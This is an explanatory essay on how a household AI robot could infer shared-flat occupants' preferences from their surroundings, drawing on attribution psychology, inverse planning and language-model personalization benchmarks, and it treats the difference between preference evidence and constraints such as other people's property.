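One person's absence gives the most direct evidence of what the other prefers. If the thermostat goes down to 18°C when Ben visits his parents and up to 22°C when Alice is away, the robot can infer that Alice prefers 18°C and Ben prefers 22°C. The usual 20°C, halfway between, then implies that they have equal say. This assumes that Alice wants the same temperature whether or not Ben is home. If she has to pay for that week's heating herself, she might choose 18°C to save money.

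Private areas, like clothing in a household budget, provide evidence about individual people. The bedroom radiators have their own valves, and if Alice's is nearly shut and Ben's is fully open, the robot can guess that Ben likes warmth more. To apply that guess to the living room, it has to assume that people's bedroom preferences carry over, which is doubtful for anyone who likes to sleep in the cold.

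When Alice and Ben have unequal access to something, swapping their preferences changes what the robot should expect to see. Suppose the souvenir mug is on a high shelf that Ben can reach easily but Alice needs a stool to reach. If Ben would always put a favourite mug there and Alice would do so one time in ten, the mug is ten times as likely to be there if it is Ben's favourite as if it is Alice's. The robot might notice the shelf and the radiator valves on its first morning, but it can use a person's absence as evidence only if it was there at the time or finds a record.

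Changes over time add equations, as long as they don't alter everything at once. A new job may change Alice's say without changing the temperature she prefers, and a new flatmate changes whom she has to accommodate. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* shows that if each person appears in two groups that affect their situation in sufficiently different ways, an observer with unlimited data can determine exactly how much weight they give to others, and can recover what they want for themselves up to a constant. The proof assumes that people know each other's wishes and care equally about everyone they live with.

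In one of the paper's experiments, three simulated chefs worked in pairs. Some wanted to cook, some to deliver dishes and some to do both. The algorithm received 1,000 records of their work in each case, either all from one pair or divided among all three pairs. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, its error in estimating what the chefs wanted for themselves fell from 0.225 with one pair to 0.016 with three, and its error in estimating their concern for each other fell from 0.076 to 0.008.

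## How do people work out who made what, and where do they err?

Every day, people judge who made what, usually from a single look at a room. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner divide this task into detecting that somebody has been at work, reconstructing what that person did, and explaining why. People use their sense of how minds work to predict what someone with a given goal would do, and their sense of how objects behave to predict what marks those actions would leave. They then reason backwards from the marks, much as RLSP does.

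Suppose a visitor to the flat finds a stool under the high shelf. Stools don't move by themselves, so somebody put it there, presumably to reach something on the shelf. Ben can reach the shelf without a stool, so the visitor can guess that it was Alice, though nothing about the stool itself identifies her.

### Was anybody here?

Order is a clue that an agent arranged something, and even infants seem to use it. *The Social Representation of the Physical World* (Lopez-Brau, 2023) describes an experiment in which 12-month-olds looked longer when a lifeless ball appeared to have tidied a messy arrangement than when it appeared to have messed up a tidy one. They showed no such difference when the ball seemed to be alive.

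One explanation is that people learn to associate order with people, because people are usually the ones who tidy up. Another is that they look for the most plausible cause, which is often a person. Schachner and Kim (2018), in *Entropy, order and agency*, distinguished between these explanations using two staircases on which each step played a note. A ball rolling down would play a descending scale on one staircase and a jumble of notes on the other. Sixty adults learned that either a billiard ball or a cartoon character called Fred would come out of a pipe at the top. A curtain then hid the staircase, and the adults heard five notes and judged whether the ball or Fred had played them.

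The table gives the average judgements, from −2 (definitely the ball) to +2 (definitely Fred).

| What people heard | A rolling ball would play a descending scale | A rolling ball would play a jumble |
|---|---|---|
| Descending scale | −0.72 | 1.07 |
| Jumbled notes | 1.20 | −0.43 |
| Ascending scale | 0.82 | 0.87 |

People attributed the same descending scale to Fred on one staircase and to the ball on the other. They also attributed jumbled notes to Fred when a ball could not have played them. On the first staircase, a ball could have played neither the ascending scale nor the jumble, yet the ascending scale scored lower. It should have scored higher if order itself had counted as evidence for Fred.

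So people can stop treating order as a sign of an agent when gravity explains it. But Schachner and Kim showed participants both possible causes, demonstrated how the staircase worked, and excluded 24 people who could not remember which steps played the highest and lowest notes. A visitor who sees Alice and Ben's neatly sorted mugs has to think of the alternative explanation unaided, and the habit of putting clean mugs at the front is a much less obvious cause than a rolling ball.

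Lopez-Brau tested how much people can work out from physics alone. The experiment showed 160 adults pictures of one to three blocks in a cardboard box. The blocks had fallen through a funnel in the top, but somebody could also have reached in through the side and moved them. A computer model dropped simulated blocks through the funnel 10,000 times and measured how closely the results resembled each picture. The model included no information about what a person might want to do with blocks, but its predictions still had a correlation of 0.86 with people's judgements about whether somebody had moved them, where 1 would be a perfect match. The weight of the blocks and the height of the box also had small effects on people's judgements.

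People may also have a quicker method. In another of Lopez-Brau's experiments, people saw seven or nine small towers of blocks for three-quarters of a second. They found a slightly crooked tower among straight ones more accurately than a straight tower among crooked ones, and faster (0.83 seconds against 0.90). Lopez-Brau suggests that attention favours the small errors that human hands make. When the blocks were pulled apart so that they no longer formed towers, the advantage in accuracy fell by more than half, which suggests that crookedness alone does not explain it. Some of the advantage remained, so part of the effect probably has nothing to do with people.

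Knowing a lot about other creatures does not guarantee this ability. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for different predators, but they fail to infer from tracks that a python is near, or from a carcass left in a tree that a leopard is near.

### What did they do, and how many of them were there?

To study the second step, Lopez-Brau showed 40 participants plans of 23 small rooms. Each room was a seven-by-seven grid with one to three doors, a possible destination in each of three corners and sometimes a few walls. Someone had come in through a door, gone directly to one of the destinations and dropped a pile of cookie crumbs on the way. From the crumbs, participants judged which destination the person was heading for and, if there were several doors, which one the person had used.

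The Bayesian model of this task adds up the routes that could have left the crumbs:

p(crumbs | door, destination) = the sum, over all routes, of p(crumbs | route) × p(route | door, destination)

Efficient routes are the most probable. If a route has n steps and passes the crumbs, the probability that the person dropped them at that spot is 1/n; otherwise it is 0. RLSP uses the same kind of sum, but with reward weights in place of a door and a destination.

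The Bayesian model's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with people's average judgements. But people could have made those judgements without reconstructing routes, by using a simpler rule such as choosing whatever was closest to the crumbs. Lopez-Brau therefore built a second model that used only the distance from the crumbs to each destination, the crumbs' average distance from the doors and the number of doors. This model was fitted to people's answers about the other rooms and could combine the cues in any way that improved its predictions, whereas the Bayesian model's settings were fixed before anyone took part. For destinations, the cue-based model reached a correlation of 0.49 and the Bayesian model 0.95.

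The comparison was somewhat unfair to the rival model. It learned only which destination people favoured, not how confident they were, even though the test partly measured confidence. It also had few rooms to learn from. A better set of cues might have narrowed the gap.

In a second experiment, which does not depend on the choice of rival model, another 40 people drew the route they thought the person had taken. Lopez-Brau counted how often the drawn routes used each door and reached each destination, and these proportions correlated at 0.89 with the first group's judgements. The drawn routes had more detours than the model's would have, but the people who drew them seem to have had much the same routes in mind as the people who only answered questions.

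People can also combine a trace with what they know of someone's habits. When 160 people saw a record of which door or destination that person had chosen on nine earlier visits, their judgements again closely matched the model's, with a correlation of 0.91. The robot did something similar when it looked into the bedrooms before deciding who had lined up the shoes.

In the experiment closest to the problem of a shared flat, 40 people judged whether one or two people had been in rooms that each contained two piles of crumbs. One person is enough to explain both piles if a sensible route passes them, and otherwise there were probably two. The Bayesian model compares all the single routes that fit with all the pairs of routes that fit. Its correlation with people's judgements was 0.76, compared with 0.19 for a model based on distances, but the 0.76 is imprecise because there were only 15 rooms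 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.91).

People departed most from the model in rooms where one answer was more likely but not certain. Lopez-Brau attributes this to the precise comparison these rooms require between one-person and two-person histories. Most features of a flat are uncertain in this way, which suggests that people would have trouble judging one. The participants also had an easier task than Alice's robot, because they knew that somebody had been in the room and that everyone walked directly to a goal. They had to say only how many people had been there, not who had left which crumbs.

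### Whose idea was it?

Even when it is clear who made two things, the idea behind both may have come from one person. If Alice and Ben each keep their tea next to the kettle, they could have chosen that spot independently because it is convenient. If they each keep it in a shoebox under the sink, one probably got the idea from the other.

Schachner, Brady and colleagues (2018), in *Intuitive archeology*, studied how adults judge whether one toy train track was copied from another. They compared a Bayesian model of these judgments with simple rules based on how similar two designs look. They found that people expect builders to prefer efficient designs and allow for this when judging copying. Two identical tracks are therefore weaker evidence of copying if both take an efficient route than if both include the same pointless detour. Pesowski, Quy and colleagues (2020), in *Children use inverse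 planning to detect social transmission in design of artifacts*, found that 52 children aged seven to nine also inferred copying less often when identical designs were efficient.

Efficiency might be a special case, since even infants expect people to take efficient routes. Hurwitz, Brady and Schachner (2019), in *Detecting social transmission in the design of artifacts via inverse planning*, therefore tested two other reasons designs might match by chance. They asked 108 adults to imagine two people in the same room, facing away from each other, each building a tool to press a button inside a box. Each tool had a coloured handle and a shaped rod, and the builders had either two or ten of each to choose from. One box had a round hole that any rod would fit, and the other had a star-shaped hole that only one rod would.

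For a single part, such as the rod, the model is short enough to write out. Let c be the probability of copying before seeing the tools, e the chance that someone who means to copy ends up with a different part, and R the number of parts that would work. If the two parts match, then

p(copied | match) = c(1 − e) / (c(1 − e) + (1 − c)/R)

Values of 0.09 for c and 0.1 for e fitted people's answers best. With these values, a match raises the probability of copying to 0.47 if ten rods would work and to 0.15 if two would. If only one would work, the probability stays at about 0.08, because both builders had to use that rod.

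Hurwitz and colleagues compared this model with three simpler ones. One left out how many parts were available, another left out which of them worked, and the third left out both and used only similarity. The full model fitted people's answers best, even after a penalty for the number of adjustable settings in each model. People were still cautious, inferring copying in only about half of the cases where the tools were identical and about 6% of those where both parts differed.

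Copying affects how much evidence the robot has. If Alice and Ben each came up with the same odd way of storing tea, the robot has evidence of two people's preferences. If one copied the other, it may have evidence of only one person's preference and the other's willingness to go along with it. The robot can't tell who copied whom from the resemblance alone, so it would need other evidence, such as which shoebox is older.

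The number of options also affects what people expect to learn from a choice. In Hurwitz and Schachner's *People use inverse planning to rationally seek social information from objects*, a stranger had chosen one object from each of two sets. To learn about the stranger, participants preferred to see the choice from the set with the greater range. By the same reasoning, a visitor who wants to know Alice's taste should look at her bookshelf before her radiators.

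### Objects left as messages

Some people arrange objects because they expect others to work out why. A broom propped diagonally across a doorway would stop hardly anyone, but most people would take it to mean they should use another door. Lopez-Brau's explanation is that whoever put it there could easily have built a proper barrier, and must have expected a hint to be enough.

The model of this has several levels. At the lowest, a passer-by sees the broom only as an obstacle and compares the effort of moving it with the benefit of going through. One level up, somebody who wants to keep this passer-by out has to pile up enough objects to make the effort too great. At the next level, the passer-by asks why anyone would have gone to that trouble, and values a door as

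reward for using it − effort of getting through + φ × probability that the other person wants it used

φ is how much the passer-by cares about the other person's wishes. At the top level, the person placing the objects expects the passer-by to care, and so leaves just one object. In simulations, one boulder was enough to turn a cooperative passer-by away from a strongly preferred door. If φ is 0, the passer-by treats the boulder only as a physical obstacle.

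Lopez-Brau tested these levels on 80 people with a story about a farmer who puts boulders in front of some pomegranate trees. Half the participants learned that hikers would think the boulders were natural, and half that hikers would know the farmer had put them there. In the first case, a single boulder suggests the farmer expects hikers not to want pomegranates much. In the second, hikers may want them a lot, but the farmer may trust them to take the hint. People drew both inferences, and the model's correlation with their judgements was 0.97. Removing the hikers' effort from the model lowered the correlation to 0.29, while removing the farmer's effort lowered it only to 0.91, so people seem to attend mainly to the inconvenience an object causes.

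People may simply learn what such objects mean, as they learn what a red light means. To test this, Lopez-Brau used household objects that don't usually carry a message, such as a plant or a chair. Some were in a doorway but easy to get past, and others were beside it. The table shows how many people concluded that they should stay away.

| Who judged, and what they saw | Object in the doorway | Object beside the doorway |
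|---|---|---|
| 160 US adults, household objects | 87.5% | 60% |
| 133 Tsimane' adults, household objects | 86% | 30% |
| 60 US adults, traffic cones and similar objects | 100% | 93% |

The Tsimane' farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon. The position of the object made a large difference in both groups, though their percentages are not directly comparable because the Tsimane' answered a differently worded question. Position hardly mattered for traffic cones, because people already knew what a cone means.

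A convention can start from a single example. In a further experiment, 160 people judged an object in a doorway and were then told that their interpretation was correct, whatever it was. Next they saw a picture hanging in another doorway. When the picture showed the same object, 67.5% thought they should keep out, compared with 44% when it showed a different one.

If Ben leaves a chair across the entrance to his room to keep people out, anyone who passes can tell what he wants. A robot that considered only the physical obstacle would move the chair and go in. A robot could also make the opposite mistake and stay out because of a chair that Ben had merely forgotten to put back, or one that somebody had put there to mislead it.

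### Giving the person too much credit

People don't always go through all three steps. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner point out that someone who sees a messy room may conclude that its occupant is disorganised without working out what anybody did there. This is quick, but it skips the step at which they would consider other explanations, such as that the occupant is packing or that a flatmate made the mess.

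In work from the late 1960s and early 1970s, the psychologist Harold Kelley described how a careful judge would weigh possible explanations. When several observations are available, his covariation principle attributes an effect to whatever is present when the effect occurs and absent when it doesn't. Suppose Alice leaves the kitchen window open. The judge would find out whether other people leave it open too (consensus), whether she leaves only this window open (distinctiveness), and whether she regularly leaves it open (consistency). If everybody leaves this window open, and Alice always does but shuts all the others, the cause is probably the window, which may stick. If only Alice leaves it open, and she regularly leaves every other window open too, the cause is probably Alice. If she left it open only once, the cause is more likely to be something about that day.

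With only one observation, the judge can't make these comparisons and has to rely on what usually causes such things. Under Kelley's discounting principle, a cause should get less credit for an effect when another plausible cause is present. This is the everyday form of explaining away. Kelley also described its counterpart, augmentation: if Alice did something despite an obstacle, her wishes should get more credit. For example, a shelf she put up although the landlord had discouraged it is stronger evidence of what she wants than one the landlord asked for.

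In an experiment that Edward Jones and Victor Harris published in 1967, students read a short essay for or against Fidel Castro's rule in Cuba, then estimated the writer's real opinion on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him). Some had learned that the writer chose which side to argue, and others that the writer was assigned a side. Students in the second group made too little allowance for the assignment when they estimated the writer's opinion.

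| How the writer came to argue that side | Estimate after a pro-Castro essay | Estimate after an anti-Castro essay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose it | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Had it assigned | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

If an assigned essay is no evidence of its writer's opinion, the two estimates in the second row should be the same. The readers did discount the assigned essays, but only by about half. People tend to infer that someone's character or opinions correspond to their behaviour, even when the situation would explain it. Psychologists call this correspondence bias, or the fundamental attribution error. A visitor with this bias might hear that Alice's lease forbids her to paint and still think she likes beige.

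Drew Walker, Kevin Smith and Edward Vul replied in 2015 that such judgements can be rational if people don't know how strongly the situation constrains behaviour. A reader may not know whether a student who hated Castro could have refused to write an essay in his favour. As long as refusal might have been possible, the essay is some evidence of what its writer thinks.

Alice's fire door gives a version of this with invented figures. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that she likes the kitchen door shut. If everyone obeys the regulation, she will shut it whatever she likes, so finding it shut leaves the estimate at 0.5. If people mostly ignore the regulation, she shuts it with probability 0.9 if she likes it shut and 0.3 if she doesn't. A robot that thinks these two situations equally likely should average them, which gives 0.95 and 0.65. Finding the door shut then raises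 its estimate to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.65) ≈ 0.59

The regulation adequately explains the shut door, but the robot is still right to think it slightly more likely that Alice likes the door shut. If the robot later learns that everyone in the building obeys the regulation, it should return that probability to 0.5.

So whether the 21-point difference between the Castro essays is an error depends on what the readers believed about the assignment and on how convincing the essays were, since someone who despises Castro would find it harder to write a passionate defence of him. But uncertainty about the situation probably doesn't fully explain the difference. In 1974, Melvin Snyder and Edward Jones reported experiments in which people wrote assigned essays before judging somebody else's. The participants knew from experience what the instructions were like and how easy they were to follow, but still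 tended to credit the other writer with the assigned opinion.

A household robot that uses a language model to interpret a room could have the same bias, because the model has learned from what people write about one another. The Castro essays would be a poor test for this bias. They are so well known that the model could recognise the experiment and give the textbook answer, yet still show the bias when interpreting a hallway.

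A better test would use unfamiliar situations and first ask the model how much freedom people have in them. For example, researchers could ask it how often tenants repaint when their lease forbids it, and how much that depends on whether they like the colour. Those answers determine how far beige walls should change the model's estimate of Alice's taste. If the estimate changes more than that, uncertainty about the lease can't explain the difference.

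## What goes wrong when an AI credits a feature to the wrong source?

Alice rents a workroom in the next street, where she may paint the walls any colour she likes, and asks her robot to decorate it. The landlord chose the beige on every wall of her flat, but the robot assumes that Alice did. It therefore paints the workroom beige, following the landlord's taste instead of hers.

The robot can also make the opposite mistake and treat something Alice chose as somebody else's doing or an accident. The table shows who really chose a feature, who the robot thinks chose it, and who is harmed by each mistake.

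| | Robot thinks Alice chose it | Robot thinks someone else chose it | Robot thinks nobody chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice chose it** | No mistake | Alice keeps the living room cool. The robot thinks Ben does, and turns up the heating when he goes away. Cost: Alice | Alice has arranged shells and driftwood on a windowsill. The robot clears them away as debris. Cost: Alice |
| **Someone else chose it** | The landlord chose beige. The robot paints Alice's workroom to match. Cost: Alice | The landlord left a desk in the hall. The robot thinks it is Ben's, gets his permission and gives it away. Cost: the landlord, and Alice's deposit | Ben has spread his papers on the floor. The robot throws them out as litter. Cost: Ben |
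| **Nobody chose it** | The chairs stand at odd angles after dinner. The robot puts them back at those angles every evening. Cost: Alice and Ben | A draught has shut Ben's door. The robot thinks he wants to be left alone and doesn't bring his laundry. Cost: Ben | No mistake |

When the robot wrongly credits Alice with a feature, it infers a preference she doesn't have, and it may apply that preference in settings unrelated to the flat. When it credits Ben with a feature that came from Alice, it loses a clue to what she wants and also misjudges what Ben wants.

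Thinking that nobody chose a feature is often the most destructive mistake, because a robot has little reason to hesitate before clearing away what it takes to be an accident. Alice can repaint a wall, but Ben can't get his papers back once the recycling lorry has taken them. The robot's makers can also easily miss his loss. If they judge the robot by Alice's satisfaction, throwing out Ben's papers may even improve its score, because she gets a tidier floor.

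You can't tell much from a robot's accuracy alone about how much harm it would do. Two robots that each attribute 95% of features correctly could do different amounts of harm if one makes its mistakes about paint and the other about papers.

### How often do language models confuse people?

The most direct measurement of such mistakes comes from chat histories rather than physical rooms. *PERSONAMEM-V2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can infer a user's preferences from long conversations in which the user rarely states them.

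They began with 1,000 invented users and gave each a background and a set of preferences. Some preferences fitted stereotypes about that kind of person, some went against them and some were neutral. For each preference, GPT-5 wrote a short conversation in which the user wanted help with something else, such as polishing an email that happened to reveal what they like to eat. The histories also included material that a model could mistake for the user's own views, such as messages written by a third person and made-up examples that users typed in to test the chatbot.

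Jiang and colleagues joined these conversations into histories of up to 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and made 128,000-token versions by adding unrelated conversations about mathematics and debugging. Each history ended with a new question from the user. In the multiple-choice format, the model chose among four reasonable replies, only one of which suited this user. In the open-ended format, the model wrote its own reply, and three copies of GPT-5-Chat judged whether it reflected the user's preference. Automatic checks rejected about 70% of the questions GPT-5 generated, including any that a model could answer without seeing the history.

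These are the combined test results of six OpenAI models: o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 Chat, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano.

| What the model had to work out | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own preferences | 42.1 ± 4.9% |
| Which preferences were other people's and not the user's | 17.5 ± 11.7% |
| Preferences that fit a stereotype | 48.9 ± 5.7% |
| Neutral preferences | 41.6 ± 3.3% |
| Preferences that go against a stereotype | 33.0 ± 5.0% |

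The 17.5% has a wide margin of error, but even its upper end, 29.2%, is well below 37.2%, the lower end for users' own preferences. If Alice pasted in a message from Ben about the vegan cake he wants for his birthday, these models might well start suggesting vegan restaurants to her.

The 17.5% figure doesn't establish that the models did worse than chance. Random guessing would get 25% of the multiple-choice questions right, but there is no comparable baseline for open-ended questions, and Jiang and colleagues do not say which format, or what mixture of the two, produced the figure.

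The length of the histories does not seem to be the problem either. Overall, the models did not do significantly better with 32,000 tokens than with 128,000. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is interpreting the clues rather than finding them.

The gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical preferences suggests that the models rely partly on what people of a certain kind usually like. This is a reasonable starting point when there is little evidence, but here the history contained evidence about the individual. A robot in a shared flat could make attribution errors in the same way. If there is a drill and a sewing machine in the hall cupboard, it might assume that the drill is Ben's and the sewing machine Alice's. If it is the other way round, the robot has misjudged both of them. PersonaMem-v2 did not test whether stereotypes affect attribution in a shared home,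 but its results suggest that people who don't fit a stereotype would be misjudged more often.

### How far to trust the figures

The users in this test were simulated, and GPT-5 generated and checked the conversations that were then used to test closely related models. One reason for caution about such data is that *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that synthetic data and automatic judges can hide weaknesses that real conversations and human judgements expose. In that study, models inferred unreliable facts about users, treated too many of those facts as relevant, and often wrote personalised replies that people did not prefer.

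Multiple-choice questions can also overstate how well a model infers a user's preferences. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, gave seven models multiple-choice questions about users' preferences, then showed them single options from the same questions and asked whether each would suit the user. The models scored well above chance on the multiple-choice version but much closer to chance on single options. The researchers suspect that models can pick out the option that differs from the rest. For instance, if a user dislikes seafood, three wrong options may all include it, so a model could choose the right one without any information about the user.

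It is hard to say whether a robot in a flat would attribute preferences more or less accurately than an AI reading a conversation. A conversation often contains a direct clue, such as an email signature, while papers on a floor may have no name on them. But the robot can check whose bedroom door the papers are outside.

### Do newer models do better?

Newer models do somewhat better on PersonaMem-v2 as a whole. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested two large open models on the multiple-choice questions, with the full chat histories provided. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B got about 57% right and DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 52%, compared with 45.6% for GPT-5-Chat in the original study. *HabitusMem* reports results by task, such as translation or writing emails, but not by whose preference was involved, so the newer models may still confuse one person's preferences with another's as often as GPT-5-Chat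 did.

Training on this kind of problem helps too. Jiang and colleagues trained a small model (four billion parameters) to keep short notes on each user and answer from them. It scored 55.2% on the multiple-choice questions and 60.7% on the open-ended ones. Again, they give no separate figure for other people's preferences.

Lu and colleagues ran a small test of whether their system could tell whose preference a chat showed. The system writes notes about a user for another model to work from, recording the evidence for each belief, when it applies and whether it still holds. The researchers wrote ten pairs of chat histories for the test. In one pair, the user says they have got into jasmine tea and later mentions buying some, for themselves in one version and as a birthday present for their sister in the other. The user then asks what to buy for themselves. The answer key gives jasmine tea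 for the first version and something new for the second.

Both models answered all ten of the "self" versions correctly. On the gift versions, Qwen got none right and DeepSeek got one. Lu and colleagues warn against reading this as a complete failure to tell the user from the sister. The user had already said that they liked jasmine tea, so it was a sensible suggestion whoever got the last packet. Lu and colleagues also inspected the notes for the ten gift versions, each on a different topic, and found the purchase recorded as a birthday present for the user's sister in all ten.

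Another of their tests shows more clearly that a model can have the right information and still act wrongly. The user had a preference that applied only when they were with their partner, and the notes included this condition in all ten cases. When the user was alone, Qwen ignored the preference every time, but DeepSeek did so only twice. Similarly, a robot might have a record that Alice orders vegetarian food only when she eats with Ben, and still order it for her when he is out.

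*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the successor to PersonaMem-v2, tests assistants on histories spread across social media, chatbots and a calendar. The best system, Claude Opus 4.8 working through Claude Code, scored 53.7% overall. The tasks cover changed preferences, sensitive events and knowing when not to personalise, but none specifically tests whether a preference belongs to the user or to somebody else. This would be hard to test with the benchmark because each simulated user combines the activity of about ten real people with similar interests, which the benchmark treats as one person's history.

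### Several people, one assistant

Some systems mix people up at an earlier stage, when they retrieve stored facts. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) put over 13,000 facts from ten long conversations into a single store. Three conversations included a speaker with the same name as someone in another conversation. When the system retrieved facts to answer a question about one of these speakers, 54% of the time it also retrieved at least one fact from another speaker's conversation. Filtering the facts by conversation partner reduced this to 30%, without losing facts that the system needed. A model may ignore a stray fact, so these figures measure how often it could have made a mistake.

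Voice assistants must also recognise who is speaking. *From Voiceprints to User Entities* (2026) cites evidence that current audio models recall what somebody said more reliably than who said it. *AFA* (2026) describes a home assistant that identifies residents by voice and keeps a separate memory for each. The paper also proposes a measure of how well an assistant avoids mixing residents up.

Even perfect voice recognition would solve only part of the problem. If Ben tells the assistant that Alice hates coriander, a system that attributes every stated preference to the speaker will record that Ben hates it.

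### Why the robot may never find out

Seeing more of the flat may not correct the robot's mistakes, because the robot also acts on its beliefs, so it later observes a flat that its own actions have partly shaped.

In the version of the shoe example where Ben might have made the row, finding it raised the probability that Alice values order from 0.5 to 0.575. Suppose that is enough for the robot to start lining up each pair as soon as its owner takes it off, so that it finds a row every morning. If it forgets its own part and still considers only Alice and Ben, each row multiplies the odds that Alice values order by 0.92/0.68, or about 1.35. Assuming each day's evidence is independent of the day before, the probability is 0.97 after ten more mornings and over 0.9999 after thirty, even though Alice may not care about shoes at all.

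The robot can avoid this false confidence by including its own actions in its model of how the flat changes. It would have made a row whatever Alice wanted, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and its estimate stays at 0.575.

However, its estimate also stays there if it is wrong. If Alice doesn't value order, the shoes would have been scattered on 32% of mornings without the robot's help. Over ten mornings, the robot would have had about a 98% chance of seeing them scattered at least once, and each sighting would have cut the odds that she values order to a quarter of their previous value. By tidying before it can see whether the shoes are scattered, the robot prevents the observations that could have corrected its estimate. To learn whether she values order, it would have to leave the shoes alone for a few days.

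Destructive mistakes can be even harder to discover. After the robot throws out Ben's papers, nothing on the floor shows they were there. Ben may assume he misplaced them, or start keeping his work in his bedroom. In either case, the robot sees a clear floor, which looks like evidence that everyone in the flat likes clear floors.

The mistake can also mislead a later observer. If Alice replaces her robot, the new one will find beige walls in both the flat and the workroom. Unless it knows who painted them, it may count them as two separate signs of her taste, even though both result from one decision by the landlord.

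### Mistakes that get written down

An assistant based on a language model often stores its conclusions as text and reads them later, so a wrong attribution can last long after the evidence for it has gone. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) followed stored memories as systems repeatedly extracted and combined them, and found that details such as timing and uncertainty can change. In one case, somebody's plan to build an academy became a statement that she was already building it, and her friends' general support became support for that particular project. A note that a shelf is "probably Alice's" could lose its "probably" in the same way.

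A model that reads such a note has little protection against it. In the same study, giving three models a distorted memory instead of a correct one raised their failure rates by 84 to 93 percentage points. When a question depended on a correct memory, deleting that memory did about as much harm, so an assistant can't avoid these failures by deleting every note it is unsure of.

A wrong note can also affect unrelated decisions. In an example from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), an assistant has stored that the user enjoys a lively home and often organises small reunions. The user then asks about buying something for a moody cat. The note made words like "lively" and "reunion", which would otherwise have had almost no chance of appearing in the reply, much more likely. If the reunions were Ben's idea, Alice could get advice about her cat based on Ben's social preferences.

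One precaution is to require repeated evidence before storing a preference. To build its simulated users, PersonaMem-v3 gave each supporting event one point if explicit, such as a like, and half a point if implicit, such as watching a video to the end. A long-term preference needed at least 20 points, or 50 if the evidence was implicit. This filters out accidents, but repetition is less convincing when the system causes it. If a feed shows Alice gardening videos because Ben once watched one on her phone, she may watch dozens of them just because they are there. PersonaMem-v3 allows for something like this at a later step, where the search for deeper motives behind a preference includes considering whether the algorithm's choice of what to show could explain the behaviour instead.

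Yoon, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling*, use a stricter check. Their assistant has to use a user's past choices to fill in details missing from a request, such as the class of a flight. They point out that a single past choice may reflect a lasting preference or be incidental. After each session, their method writes a description of the user's preference and compares it with the record of all past sessions. It stores the description only if the record supports it, and otherwise revises it up to five times.

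On requests that gave no other clues, the check raised GPT-5's score from 48 to 76 out of 100 when the missing detail had appeared only once in the user's history, and from 21 to 40 when it had never appeared.

But an unreliable record makes the check unreliable. The histories in this benchmark come from existing dialogue datasets, so they contain none of the tested assistant's own guesses, as histories in everyday use would. Suppose Alice asks for a flight, and the assistant guesses that she wants economy class because Ben always flies economy. The booking then goes into her history. The next time the assistant checks that history, it will count the booking as evidence that Alice prefers economy, unless it has recorded that it chose the class itself.

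## If a feature is someone else's doing, is it evidence about the principal or a limit to respect?

Suppose the robot correctly works out that Ben bought the tall bookcase in the living room, assembled it and put it there. The bookcase may still be evidence of what Alice wants, and Ben may have a claim to it that the robot has to respect whatever Alice wants. For either reason, the robot could be wrong to ignore the bookcase as having nothing to do with Alice.

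### Evidence, limit, both or neither

Something that another person made can be evidence about Alice because she selected it. When she was looking for a home, she saw two flats at the same rent and took the one with a bath. The landlord had the bath put in, but her choice suggests that she likes baths. (It suggests this more strongly than her staying on does, since she may stay only because moving is expensive.)

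She may also have responded to it. The landlord's wardrobe blocks half of her bedroom window, and she has squeezed her desk into the corner that still gets daylight. The wardrobe alone reveals nothing about her, but together with the desk it shows that she wants daylight enough to put up with a cramped space.

The principal may also resemble the person who made the feature. If Alice and Ben decided to live together because they both like quiet evenings, the felt pads Ben stuck under his chairs are weak evidence that Alice dislikes scraping noises too.

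A limit, or constraint, is different because it holds whatever Alice prefers. It can come from somebody's right (the bathroom shelf belongs to Ben), a rule (a fire regulation requires the kitchen door to stay shut), or an unwritten norm (people in Alice's building don't run their washing machines after ten at night).

Being evidence doesn't stop a feature from being a limit, so there are four possible combinations.

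| | Limits the robot | Doesn't limit the robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence about Alice** | The landlord bans cats. Alice is allergic to them and chose the building for that reason. | A former tenant left a shelf over the radiator. Alice keeps books on it but has moved her plants away from the heat. |
| **Not evidence about Alice** | A regulation keeps the fire door shut. | A former tenant's sticker is inside a cupboard that nobody opens. |

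### Two places in the same calculation

The difference is easiest to see in how the robot chooses an action. In a state s, it has a set of possible actions A(s). A set of constraints C lists the combinations of state and action that are off limits. The robot first removes those:

A_C(s) = A(s) without every action a for which (s, a) is in C

The robot then picks the action in A_C(s) with the highest expected reward for Alice, given everything it has observed. Evidence changes the expected reward, and a constraint changes which actions the robot compares.

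Take Ben's bookcase, with invented figures. Removing it is worth 4 units to Alice if she dislikes it and costs her 4 if she likes it. The robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that she dislikes it, so the expected value of removal is zero. Then Alice says that she can't stand the thing. The probability rises to 0.95, and the expected value of removal becomes

0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 4 = 3.6

A robot that treated the bookcase only as evidence would now take it apart, even though Alice's remark shows only what she likes. Neither that remark nor further remarks from her will settle whether the robot may dismantle Ben's furniture. If the bookcase is Ben's to keep, removing it without his agreement is not in A_C(s), so the robot leaves the 3.6 out of its comparison. The remark still gives the robot a reason to ask Ben whether he would move the bookcase, or to turn Alice's armchair the other way.

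By contrast, if Ben says he doesn't mind losing the bookcase, the robot is again allowed to remove it but has learned nothing about Alice's taste. So one way to tell evidence from a limit is to ask whose word would change the robot's answer.

Replacing the limit with a penalty doesn't give the same result. If the robot counts Ben's claim as a cost of 3, it will remove the bookcase, because 3.6 is more than 3. A cost of 5 would save the bookcase, but only until it bothered Alice twice as much and the expected value of removal reached 7.2. (A limit need not be absolute, though. Ben can lift it, and a fire behind the bookcase might justify breaking it.)

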